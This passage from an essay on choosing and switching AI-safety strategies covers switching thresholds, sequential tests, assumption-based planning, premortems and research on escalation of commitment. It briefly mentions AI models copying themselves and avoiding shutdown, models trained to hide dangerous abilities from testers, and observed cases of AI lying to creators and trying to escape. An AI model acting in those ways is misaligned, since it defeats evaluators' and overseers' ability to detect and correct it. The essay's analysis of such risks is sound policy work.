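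If the signal comes, the organisation switches and its probability of success is 0.69, which is 0.03 higher than if it had stayed with A. If no signal comes, it stays with A and gains nothing. Since the signal comes 20% of the time, watching for it raises the overall probability of success by 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.006. Knowing for certain whether H is true would add 0.026, so the signal provides a bit less than a quarter of the benefit of perfect information.

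If half the signals come too late to act on, whether H is true or false, the value halves to 0.003. People disagree about how often warnings about AI would come in time, and the answer affects every estimate of this kind.

The weaker signal, with its ratio of 3, is worth nothing on its own, because it would change the organisation's belief but not what it does. A measure of belief alone would not show this. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, ranks possible indicators of AI risk by "value of information", which is how much an answer would be expected to change a forecaster's belief, as a share of the forecaster's total uncertainty. If the weaker signal came 60% of the time when H is true and 20% when it is false, it would score about 12% on this measure, against 21% for the stronger one. The ranking is useful for understanding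 why people disagree, but an organisation choosing between strategies also needs to know whether the answer would move its belief across a threshold for acting differently.

Their results also suggest that a likelihood ratio of 6 is optimistic. The best question in their comparison, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, scored an average of 6.34% with eight skilled forecasters. The best of the popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. There were only eight forecasters, and they were judging whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, a much more distant question than what governments would agree to within three years. Still, anyone who thinks they have found a signal that settles a fifth or more of their uncertainty should probably check it again.

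Monitoring that takes no resources never makes the expected result worse, because people can always ignore what they learn. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage and I. J. Good with the proof for evidence learned with certainty and extends it to uncertain evidence. Real monitoring takes staff and attention, though, and in the example it would be a mistake if this lowered the probability of success by more than 0.006.

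Graves's extension matters because political evidence is often uncertain. Suppose a diplomat tells the organisation that the joint statement has been agreed in private, and the organisation is 70% confident that this is true. The updated probability of H is a weighted average of the two earlier results, 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.45, which is just below the threshold. The organisation would have to be 76% confident before switching.

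The starting probability determines whether a signal is worth watching for. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, showed that a doctor who can order a test has two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the first, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the second, the doctor should treat without testing. With the stronger signal, and assuming that watching has no drawbacks, the two thresholds in the example are about 13% and 67.5%. Someone who gives a halt a 5% chance would stay inside the developer even after the joint statement, and someone who gives it 80% should already have left. Only people between those limits have a reason to wait for the statement. Two colleagues with different starting probabilities can therefore agree about what a signal means and still disagree about whether it is worth naming as a tripwire.

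### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a signal that appears when H is false, and a miss is the absence of the signal when H is true. In the example, after a false alarm the organisation starts a campaign that governments will reject, and loses 0.12, including 0.02 from switching. After a miss, it stays inside the developer when a halt was possible, and forgoes the 0.13 it would have gained by switching. The threshold is close to one half because the two mistakes are about equally bad. If someone thought missing a chance of a halt was three times as bad as a futile campaign, their threshold would be 0.25.

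An organisation can usually make its signal stricter, such as a signed treaty on chip inspections, or looser, such as a friendly speech from a minister. The invented figures below show what could happen if it switched strategies every time the signal appeared.

| Version of the signal | Seen if H is true | Seen if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H afterwards | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
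| Loose | 80% | 25% | 3.2 | 0.44 | −0.003 |
| Middle | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.60 | +0.006 |
| Strict | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.79 | +0.006 |

The loose version catches most of the cases in which governments would agree, but H is so unlikely at the outset that false alarms outnumber real ones, and switching in response to it is worse than never switching. The strict version misses 70% of the real opportunities but is still worth about as much as the middle one, because it almost never leads the organisation to switch wrongly. A tripwire that will probably never go off can therefore still be reasonable to set. However, the strict version would be more likely to go off too late, since a treaty takes longer than a statement.

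### Several weak signals

Most evidence about governments comes in small pieces, and an organisation can easily go wrong by judging each piece separately. Suppose a signal with a ratio of 3 arrives every few months. The first signal raises the staff's probability from 0.20 to 0.43, and they correctly conclude that it is not enough to make them switch. If they start again from 0.20 each time, they will never switch, however many signals arrive. But if they start from 0.43 when the second signal arrives, it brings the odds to 9 to 4 and the probability to 0.69.

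Multiplying the ratios is right only if the signals are independent, meaning that once we know whether H is true, seeing one signal doesn't change the chance of seeing another. Two newspapers reporting the same speech count as one signal, so the probability should stay at 0.43. Most real cases are somewhere in between. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a search for questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, that would narrow the disagreement between people worried about AI and sceptics. One of the best questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Several such questions together might close more of it, but the researchers couldn't say how people would update on a combination because they didn't know how strongly the answers were correlated.

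The simplest rule is to require a particular combination of signals, chosen in advance. McCaslin and colleagues found that experts often joined weak signals with "and" to make a stronger one, and they suggest using "or" when a strong signal misses too many of the cases that matter. Suppose two independent signals each appear 60% of the time if H is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Both appear 36% of the time if H is true and 4% if it is false, which gives a ratio of 9. At least one appears 84% of the time if H is true and 36% if it is false, which gives a ratio of 2.3. Either signal alone is worth nothing to the organisation, but a rule of switching when both appear is worth about 0.0055, nearly as much as the single strong signal.

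Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test is the standard method for evidence that keeps arriving. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces it to the Second World War, when Friedman and W. Allen Wallis were statisticians for the American government. A naval officer had complained that ammunition tests ran for a fixed number of rounds even when an experienced observer could have seen the answer much earlier. Friedman and Wallis couldn't solve the problem and took it to Wald.

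Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, lets the investigator choose how much risk of each wrong decision to accept. After every observation, the investigator multiplies the likelihood ratios so far. If the product reaches an upper boundary, the investigator decides for H, and if it falls to a lower boundary, against H. In between, the investigator takes another observation. With a false alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives inequalities from which the boundaries are approximately

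upper: (1 − β) / α

lower: β / (1 − α)

An organisation that accepts 10% false alarms and 20% misses would use boundaries of 8 and about 0.22. If the signals are independent and each appears 60% of the time when H is true and 20% of the time when H is false, each signal that appears multiplies the product by 3 and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.5. Two signals in a row bring the product to 9, so the organisation switches. Three absences in a row bring the product to 0.125, so the organisation stops watching and stays with A. A signal, an absence and another signal bring the product to 4.5, so the organisation keeps watching.

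In that last case, Wald's rule and the switching threshold disagree. A product of 4.5 is above the 3.7 that justifies a switch in the example, so an organisation that had to choose then should switch. But switching the first time the product passes 3.7 could mean a false alarm rate of up to about 27%. It may be better to wait for the next signal if it will come soon and waiting does little harm, but waiting is too risky if developers might build the systems the organisation fears in the meantime. Wald's boundaries come from the error rates that an investigator is willing to accept, and someone choosing an AI strategy has to derive those rates from the harm that each mistake and each month of delay would do.

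Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the sequential test in many cases needs at most half as many observations as a fixed-length test. The 1948 proof assumes independent observations and two exactly specified hypotheses. With dependent observations, the limits on the error rates still hold, but the likelihood ratios are harder to calculate, and nobody has good estimates of them for AI policy.

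### When the inputs are guesses

Nobody has measured any of the success probabilities in the example, and small changes to them can shift the threshold enough to affect the choice. If the campaign's probability of success with willing governments is 0.80 instead of 0.85, the threshold rises from 0.48 to 0.60, and the organisation that saw the joint statement has no reason to prefer either strategy. If its probability of success with unwilling governments is 0.55 instead of 0.50, the threshold falls to 0.35, and even the weaker signal is enough to reverse the choice.

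People's estimates of AI risk vary by much more than 0.05. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, cites an extreme case in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times apart, depending on how they were asked. They gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. People who know more about the subject may give steadier estimates, and the survey suggests that those who have thought more about the risk would not give radically lower ones. But a threshold calculated from guesses made on a single occasion deserves little trust.

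Few strategists publish numbers of this kind. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk of an AI takeover under five plans that suit different levels of political will. The estimate was 7% under the most demanding plan and 75% where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. These figures would not fill the table in the example, because each one covers a plan only in the political conditions it is meant for. The threshold also depends on how a plan does in the wrong conditions, such as when governments reject a campaign for a halt.

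One organisation can't change the chance of catastrophe by 15 percentage points, but if all the differences and the switching cost are a thousand times smaller, the threshold is still 0.48. Only the value of watching shrinks, to 0.000006. An organisation can therefore use the formula if it can estimate the ratio of what it would gain by being right to what it would lose by being wrong, which is easier than estimating the chance of catastrophe. It can also calculate how good the campaign would have to be to justify moving now, then ask whether anyone believes it is that good.

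### More than two strategies

With one hypothesis and three strategies, each pair of strategies has its own threshold. Suppose the organisation could also test models and press for laws based on the results, with a success probability of 0.78 if governments would agree to a halt and 0.57 if they wouldn't. Ignoring switching costs, work inside a developer is best when the probability of H is below 27%, testing is best between 27% and 50%, and the campaign is best above 50%. An organisation that compared only developer work and the campaign would switch to the campaign at 40%, when testing would be better than either.

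Different strategies also depend on different hypotheses. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises Barnett and Scher for working out what each of their four scenarios needs to go well. According to the essay, the halt they prefer needs the fewest conditions and could succeed in several ways. Counting conditions is a useful check when nobody trusts the probabilities, but it can mislead, because a plan with one very unlikely condition may be worse than a plan with four likely ones.

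A funder can also split its money between the strategies. This can beat putting everything into the better one when returns diminish, as they usually do, but not when results grow in proportion to spending. Suppose that the good each strategy does grows with the square root of its budget, so that four times the money does twice the good, and that the whole budget would do half as much good in the campaign as inside the developer. The best split then gives the campaign one fifth. If new evidence makes the two equally good, its share should rise to one half. Such a funder should move money gradually as the evidence changes, so there is no single point at which to switch. A small campaign that already exists also makes a later move easier, because it has staff and contacts. A researcher can't divide her one career so easily, so the simple threshold fits her better.

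### Strategies that change whether H is true

The calculation so far has used the same probability of H whichever strategy the organisation follows, which is doubtful in the example because campaigns are meant to make governments agree. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. The classic formula requires the probability of disease to be independent of the outcomes. This requirement fails when doctors define the disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot, and using the formula anyway counts that event twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by treating the patient's underlying condition as certain and calculating a threshold for the risk of the event instead.

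For AI strategies the simplest repair is to use two probabilities. Let p be the chance that governments would agree if the organisation stays inside the developer, and p + d the chance if it campaigns. With the same success probabilities and a switching cost of 0.02, the campaign is better when

p > 0.48 − 1.4 · d

If campaigning adds 5 percentage points to the chance of agreement, the threshold falls to 0.41, so the weaker signal would justify a switch. If campaigning adds 25 points, the threshold falls to 0.13. The organisation's starting probability of 0.20 is already above that, so it has reason to campaign without any signal.

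One small organisation probably adds almost nothing, so it may be right to wait. But many organisations together might add a lot, and if each waits until governments look ready, governments may never face the pressure that would make them ready, even though every organisation applied its own threshold correctly. Work inside a developer could also raise p if the developer's evidence persuades governments that the danger is real, or lower it if the developer's success convinces them that companies have the problem under control.

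This also affects which signal to choose. A joint statement by two governments is evidence that p is high, while a campaign that changes one government's position is evidence about d and could justify a switch even while most governments still oppose a halt.

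## Methods for finding the conditions to state

An organisation needs a hypothesis and a signal before it can calculate a switching threshold. The example about governments and a halt included both, but real plans rest on many hypotheses, some of them unwritten. Planners in armies, flood agencies and companies have developed ways of finding these hypotheses.

### Assumption-based planning

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out a method that the research institute RAND had developed over four years, drawing on its long-range planning work for the US Army. RAND's 2002 description of a later book on the method says that unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making. Dewar's book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, has five steps:

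1. List the assumptions behind the plan, including the unwritten ones.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing, meaning that the plan would need major changes if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning that plausible events could make them fail while the plan is running.
3. For each of these, name signposts, which are events that would show the assumption weakening.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the assumption less likely to fail.
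5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

The foundation that funds tests of AI models, for example, assumes that developers will let outsiders test a model before release. The assumption is load-bearing because results that arrive after a release can't prevent it, and vulnerable because a developer in a hurry can refuse. One signpost would be a major developer releasing a model that no outsider had tested. The foundation could shape events by pressing for a law that guarantees access, and hedge by training its testers to work with only what the public can use.

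Both of those actions repair the plan without comparing it with another. In *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, Dewar (2009) describes the method as having a relatively narrow use, which is to test and improve an existing plan. But beSpacific's *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies* reports that a later RAND team that included Dewar used it to assess rival counterterrorism strategies. To do the same for AI, the foundation would list the assumptions of the halt strategy and the inside strategy as well as its own. It would then look for assumptions that only one strategy needs, because the failure of a shared assumption may not change the ranking.

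### Adaptive pathways and the Thames

A signpost also has to appear early enough for someone to act on it. Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and her colleagues developed a planning method for this problem in 2013. In their method, every measure, such as a flood wall of a certain height, works until conditions pass an "adaptation tipping point". The planner draws the measures as lines on a diagram like a subway map. At each tipping point the planner has to switch to another line, and the map shows which lines are still available.

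London already had a plan of this kind, the Thames Estuary 2100 Plan, which dates from 2012 and covers the Thames Barrier, eight other major barriers and more than 330 km of walls and embankments. The plan leaves open whether to build a new barrier or improve the Thames Barrier in the long term, according to the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023). The Environment Agency, which is in charge of the plan, checks a set of indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, as it explains in *Taking an adaptive approach*. The ten-year review used ten indicators, from sea level and river flows to people and property. Some show whether the defences are adequate. Others, the agency wrote in its five-year review (2016), help to show whether the estuary is changing in ways not foreseen in the plan, and the planned type of intervention needs to be reconsidered.

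The date for acting depends on the lead time, which is how long a measure takes to plan and build. If the sea is rising by r millimetres a year and the measure takes L years, work has to start while the sea can still rise by

r · L

before the old defences stop being enough. With an invented rate of 5 mm a year and a lead time of 30 years, that is 150 mm. If the rate turns out to be 8 mm and the lead time 35 years, it is 280 mm, and the right moment to start may already have passed.

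The ten-year review of 2021 found that sea level rise in the estuary had accelerated and that climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster, as the agency reports in *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*. The review also found that the agency needed to understand better how it would manage the Barrier and its closures. The agency now says in its *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project* that upgrades will take significantly longer than it thought and that some defences need raising earlier.

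The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists other changes in the 2023 plan, including a corrected forecast of intertidal habitat loss by 2105, which fell from 1,200 hectares to 598. It also describes a greater effort to help some communities in the outer estuary live with a flood risk that the agency expects to grow. This is the closest to a change of strategy, since the other changes mostly alter dates and quantities. The agency published a summary of a 15-year review in August 2026.

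Sea level suits this method because it changes slowly and anyone can measure it. AI abilities may grow exponentially, in which case the warning has to come at a fraction of the dangerous level. Suppose a measured ability doubles every six months and governments need two years to set up a halt. The ability would double four times in those two years, so governments would have to start when it was at one sixteenth of the level they feared. Most people would see nothing to worry about at that point, and if reviews took place every five years, the entire two years could fall between them.

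Another difficulty with the Thames plan is that the Environment Agency owns just 12% of the estuary's flood defences, according to the chair of its advisory group in an agency press release. Even if the agency correctly identifies when a wall should be raised, it may still depend on the wall's owner to raise it. AI strategists face a similar problem, so a foundation should tie its conditions to actions it can take itself, such as moving its grants.

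### The premortem and the double crux

Staff are often bad at finding the weak points of a plan they like, or reluctant to mention them. The psychologist Gary Klein described a method for addressing this, called the premortem, in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. The leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading out one reason each until all the reasons are listed. The team uses the list to strengthen the plan. Because the exercise requires everyone to raise doubts, nobody looks disloyal for doing so.

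The instruction needs a small change when the team is choosing between strategies. A team told that AI has caused a catastrophe will list everything that could go wrong with AI, and much of that would have gone wrong under any plan. The leader should instead say that it is 2030 and everyone in the room agrees the money should have gone to the halt campaign, then ask what happened. An answer such as "the tests were fine but no company ever delayed a model because of them" is already close to a condition.

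The double crux is a similar method for two people who disagree, developed by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Each person looks for a crux, a claim that would change their conclusion if they changed their mind about it. They then look for a claim that is a crux for both of them and that they disagree about, preferably one that evidence can settle.

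Suppose Anna wants the foundation to keep funding tests and Ben wants it to pay for a halt campaign. Anna says she would give up on testing if developers released models that outside testers had found dangerous. Ben says he would support testing if developers reliably held such models back. They expect different things from the developers, so they have found a double crux and can wait for the same evidence. The search would fail if Ben believed that a sufficiently capable model would fool any tester, because then he wouldn't care whether developers respected the results. He and Anna would need to argue about deception first.

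### Ranking the evidence

These methods can produce dozens of candidates. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to rank such a list in what it called an adversarial collaboration, and published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments), and 11 people worried about it, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view before looking for cruxes.

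Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, explain how they got from about 250 ideas to a ranking. They turned the most promising ideas into questions and asked for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each. Four questions got about an hour. Participants gave the probability of the event, P(C), and the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happened, P(U | C). The researchers combined these with each person's overall forecast, P(U), to work out the missing number:

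P(U | no C) = [P(U) − P(C) · P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

In the paper's illustration, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, her risk estimate would rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate must fall to 15.7% for the weighted average to remain 20%. A question's score is its value of information as a share of the person's total uncertainty. Alice's question scores about 2%, close to the score of the best question the worried group found.

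| Event by 2030 | Median score, worried group | Median score, sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
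| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Each group would learn most from hearing that people like themselves had changed their minds. That isn't much use as a condition to state in advance, because those people would first have to find some other evidence. Individuals did better with questions that suited them. The median person's own best question scored 5.29% in the worried group and 9.53% in the sceptical group.

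The question about METR did the most to narrow the gap between the two sides, and was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant. Even this question would close only a little of the gap between a typical pair, given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake puts the risk at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%. If METR finds the abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake hardly moves, so the gap widens to about 30 percentage points. If it doesn't, Yael drops to 19.4% and the gap narrows to about 19. Yael's average forecast after the answer is still 22.9%, as the conservation of expected evidence requires. The gap shrinks in expectation only because Blake thinks the alarming finding is less likely than Yael does. Anna and Ben should therefore look for an event whose probability they disagree about a lot.

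Eight weeks of discussion moved the median sceptic's estimate from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median worried participant's from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Yet worried participants often had not expected policy events to change their forecasts much. If people predict their own reactions this badly, a condition someone writes without much thought may not describe what would persuade them.

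Extra thought can reverse the answer. For one question, the worried group forecast the risk of existential catastrophe if two AI disasters occurred, the second larger than the first. Their median forecast was 37% after ten minutes and 17% after an hour, the latter lower than their forecast without any disaster. An organisation should spend at least an hour on each condition and come back to it on another day.

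A question can resolve "yes" early, but a "no" is not final until the deadline, which for nearly all of them is in 2030. By December 2026, no disclosed incident had come near the 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days that would count as a warning shot, no international agreement had paused AI research for six months, and bills to require testing were still before Congress. The question about METR is harder to judge. The cyberattacks of 2026 do not settle it, because a "yes" requires an evaluator to conclude that models can do all three things in the wild.

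### From beliefs about risk to strategies

The collaboration concerned beliefs about risk, and the best evidence about risk can be useless for choosing a strategy. A war between major powers would raise the worried group's median estimate of the risk to 40%, but it might damage the prospects of testing and of a halt equally. Compulsory testing in the United States had a median score of zero in both groups, although someone deciding whether to fund tests would want to know about it. The groups also disagreed on whether it would happen, with median estimates of 80% among the worried and 10% among the sceptics.

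To rank evidence about strategies, a study's question would have to be how much better one strategy does than another, instead of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For each event, participants would forecast the chance of catastrophe if the money funds testing and if it funds a halt campaign, first assuming the event happens and then assuming it doesn't. If an event would reverse the choice, its value as evidence is its probability times the gain from switching, as with the joint statement on chip inspections.

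The study would also need different participants. Supporters of testing, of a halt and of work inside AI developers could all come from the worried group, so dividing participants into worried people and sceptics would miss these supporters' disagreement over strategy. To find questions for them, researchers could interview specialists, as McCaslin and colleagues did with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Those interviews produced questions that were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones on forecasting sites.

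Participants would have to separate what an event causes from what it reveals, which most people in the collaboration apparently didn't do. Someone might become more worried on hearing that Congress had passed strict AI laws, because something alarming must have prompted them, and still think the laws reduced the risk. A funder of testing needs to know the effect on risk. Researchers could check whether participants predicted the events correctly, but not whether they were right about the difference those events made, because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise.

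### Four conditions for a funder of AI tests

The foundation already has a condition about governments delaying releases. The table adds four conditions about other assumptions behind the testing strategy. The numbers are illustrative, and a real foundation would have to derive them from its own switching threshold.

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Deadline | Judge | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
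| Tests give clear answers | Verdicts on whether new models could help someone make biological weapons: "dangerous", "not dangerous" or "can't tell" | More than half of at least eight verdicts are "can't tell" | 31 December 2028 | Three biosecurity specialists with no grants from the foundation | The money for these tests goes to the halt campaign |
| Answers come in time | Dates of verdicts and of model releases | Fewer than three quarters of verdicts come before the release | 31 December 2027 | An outside auditor | Half the testing budget goes to training safety researchers to work inside developers |
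| Models can't hide abilities from testers | A blind trial with ten models, some of which another team has trained to conceal a dangerous ability | Testers misjudge three or more of the ten | 30 June 2028 | A referee who holds the sealed list of answers | Half the testing budget goes to the halt campaign |
| Developers act on bad results | Releases postponed for at least three months after an outside tester's "dangerous" verdict | Fewer than half of at least four such verdicts lead to a delay | 31 December 2028 | One person chosen by Anna, one by Ben, and a third chosen by those two | All new grants go to the halt campaign |

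The first condition comes from the list of load-bearing assumptions, and the fourth is Anna and Ben's double crux. The second has the earliest deadline because its action takes the longest to have an effect, since new researchers need a year or two of training before a developer will hire them.

A premortem would probably suggest the third condition, since dangerous models passing their tests is an obvious way for testing to fail. If a coin toss decides which models have something to hide, testers who are guessing will misjudge three or more about 95% of the time, while testers who are right nine times out of ten will do so about 7% of the time. That result is therefore around 13 times as likely if the testers are guessing as if they are 90% accurate, which makes it much stronger evidence than most news about AI policy. However, the test uses models that people trained to deceive, and a model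 that learned to deceive by itself might be harder to catch.

The same premortem might produce the complaint critics make about METR's graph, that it attracts investment in AI. The foundation has no good indicator for this, because investors have little reason to explain their decisions. The director could still state it as a mind-changing criterion and ask her staff to look for a measurable indicator.

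The actions differ because the failures favour different rivals. Late answers are a problem for outsiders, but people inside a developer can test a model while it is still in training. Unclear answers do less harm to the case for a halt, which doesn't depend on proving that a particular model is dangerous. The last action is the most doubtful of the four, because if developers ignore a "dangerous" verdict, governments may ignore it too, and then the halt campaign also has little chance. Before signing, the foundation should check that it would still prefer the campaign if nobody listened to testers.

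It also has to decide what to do if two conditions are met at once. If verdicts come late and developers also ignore them, the second condition requires moving half the budget towards the developers, and the fourth requires giving all new grants to the campaign. The fourth should take priority, because safety researchers can achieve little at companies that release models after outsiders have found them dangerous.

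## Arguments for and against fixing the conditions in advance

Writing the foundation's conditions properly would take its staff weeks, and in 2028 one of them might require something that no longer makes sense. The staff could instead promise to read the evidence carefully and change plans when it calls for that. Anyone who thinks written conditions are better has to defend five premises:

1. People who have invested in a strategy explain away bad news about it.
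2. Criteria set beforehand reduce this.
3. Planners can describe the decisive evidence before they see it.
4. The evidence will arrive while there is still time to change strategy.
5. The benefit is greater than the harm from rigidity and from people gaming the criteria.

### Do people explain away bad news?

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play a company's financial officer. One of two divisions received $10 million of research money, and the students learned how both did over the next five years before dividing another $20 million between them. Half the students chose the first recipient themselves, and the rest read that a predecessor had chosen it. In each half, some learned that the chosen division had done well, and others that it had done badly. On average, students who had picked a division and seen it do badly gave it about $13 million, while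 the other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $10 million.

Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. Students who read that a predecessor had made the bad choice gave the struggling division several million less than students who had made it themselves, although both groups saw the same figures. A critic could object that a struggling division may be the one that most needs money, but that would not explain why the two groups gave different amounts.

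A 2012 meta-analysis of later experiments by Sleesman and colleagues concluded, according to Liang's *The goal is attainable* (2021), that the wish to justify oneself is a powerful cause of escalation and that working professionals are no less prone to it than students. Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have been less successful. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation. Its 365 participants put more money into the more promising projects, according to FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. The same entry lists a 2022 replication with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose analysis was registered in advance, partly supports Staw. Escalation is probably real, but weaker or more dependent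 on circumstances than the 1976 figures suggest.

The cause matters as much as the size, because it determines who can be trusted to judge. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, compared two explanations in an experiment on launching a new product. Managers might escalate because they took part in the first decision, or because they thought well of the product to begin with. To separate the two, they modelled how a manager updates an estimate of one fact, such as market share:

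new estimate = a · (new information) + b · (old estimate) + c · (overall opinion of the product)

The weights a and b should reflect how reliable the new information and the old estimate are. The weight c should be zero, because once the manager has taken the old estimate into account, liking a product is no evidence about its market share. Biyalogorsky and colleagues found that the improper use of favourable early beliefs drove escalation, and that involvement in the first decision was not necessary for it.

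If that is right, the foundation can't solve the problem by replacing the head of its testing programme with another enthusiast for testing. The new head would have no past decision to defend, but would still read ambiguous news from governments as encouraging. AI organisations may be especially prone to this because they tend to recruit people who already accept their theory of change. However, no experiment seems to have tested this on AI strategists.

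### Do criteria set beforehand help?

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared techniques for making people more responsive to evidence about a losing course of action. Three worked best: making a bad result less threatening to the person responsible, judging people by how they decided instead of by how things turned out, and setting minimum targets beforehand with an agreement that missing them would lead to a change of policy. According to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, a later team repeated the work on accountability with materials as close to the originals as possible and could not reproduce the effects. That replication did not test minimum targets, but it is a reason for caution about the whole experiment.

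The result for targets also looks different when experienced managers write their own. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports controlled experiments in which senior executives decided whether to launch a product and later whether to drop it after poor results. The executives showed a strong bias towards keeping it. Of the five decision aids tested, better information and having executives commit at launch to their own stopping rule both helped little. Boulding and colleagues thought the managers had trouble defining an accurate rule in a complex situation. An informed rule from an outside source reduced the bias, and bringing in a new person for the second decision reduced it slightly more, but neither removed it completely.

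Liang adapted the same kind of case and found that a stopping rule can make things worse. In the first of two experiments, 128 MBA students read about a company that makes emission valves for cars. Some launched a new valve themselves, and others took over from someone who had. Half were told the valve had to keep at least 25% of the market. After two years it had 23.75%, and the students decided whether to continue. In the second experiment, with 129 students, the minimum was 10% and the valve had 9.5%. The table gives the percentage of students who chose to continue.

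| Result and minimum | Who launched the product | With a stopping rule | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.75%, minimum 25% | The student | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 23.75%, minimum 25% | Someone else | 68.8% | 35.5% |
| 9.5%, minimum 10% | The student | 65% | 60% |
| 9.5%, minimum 10% | Someone else | 56% | 25% |

In every row, the product had missed the minimum and most of the students with a rule broke it. Only the differences in the "someone else" rows are statistically significant. They are also more worrying, because the rule cancelled most of the benefit of a fresh decision-maker. Liang's explanation is that the minimum became a goal in its own right, and that people try harder when a goal is close. A simpler explanation is that students who knew about the 25% minimum also knew that 23.75% was nearly acceptable, while the others could compare it only with the company's more ambitious plan.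 The experiment used results just below the minimum, so it didn't test how a rule affects decisions after clear failures.

The foundation should expect near misses, though. It promised to move half its money if fewer than two G7 governments delayed a release over a test, and after one delay in 2028 its staff would feel they were almost there. A sliding scale would reduce the temptation to leave the money in place. If half the money moves when no government has acted, and a quarter when one has, the second delay decides where a quarter of the budget goes instead of half. The foundation could also have outsiders set the numbers, as in the version of the stopping rule that helped the executives.

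### Can planners describe the decisive evidence?

AI safety already has an example of people naming the right evidence and still failing to use it. Around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely take notice if anyone ever caught an AI lying to its creators or trying to escape. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) recall this argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Researchers have since observed both behaviours, and the response was "more or less, a collective shrug". The models tried to escape only some of the time and only in contrived laboratory scenarios, and they may have been playing a role. The people who made the prediction had not specified how often the behaviour must occur, in what setting, or whom it had to convince.

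Ambiguous results also lead people to keep investing in a failing strategy. In an experiment by Bragger and colleagues, one group of investors saw steady losses, while another saw varying losses and occasional gains with the same average. The second group kept investing significantly longer. People who could buy more information stopped sooner than those who could not. Those who write a condition can allow for this by counting events over its whole period, so that one good month doesn't restart the debate, and by reserving money for a better test if the first result is unclear.

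Unforeseen developments are harder to deal with. Suppose that in November 2028 only one government has delayed a release, but a new treaty will make tests compulsory from January. The condition would then require the foundation to leave testing just as testing became most useful. An outside judge could have the power to suspend the required action when something happens that nobody considered when writing the condition. A new interpretation of events already on the list should not count, because people often explain bad news away by reinterpreting it.

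The opposite surprise, evidence against the strategy that nobody listed, weakens the third premise less. A listed condition only has to be sufficient for a change of course, so the foundation can still change earlier for other reasons. The premise is therefore plausible in a modest form, in which planners need to describe a few observations that would be decisive in most of the futures they can imagine. That is easier for steps in a theory of change than for AI risk as a whole, where the Forecasting Research Institute searched for decisive questions and found mostly weak ones.

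### Will the evidence arrive in time?

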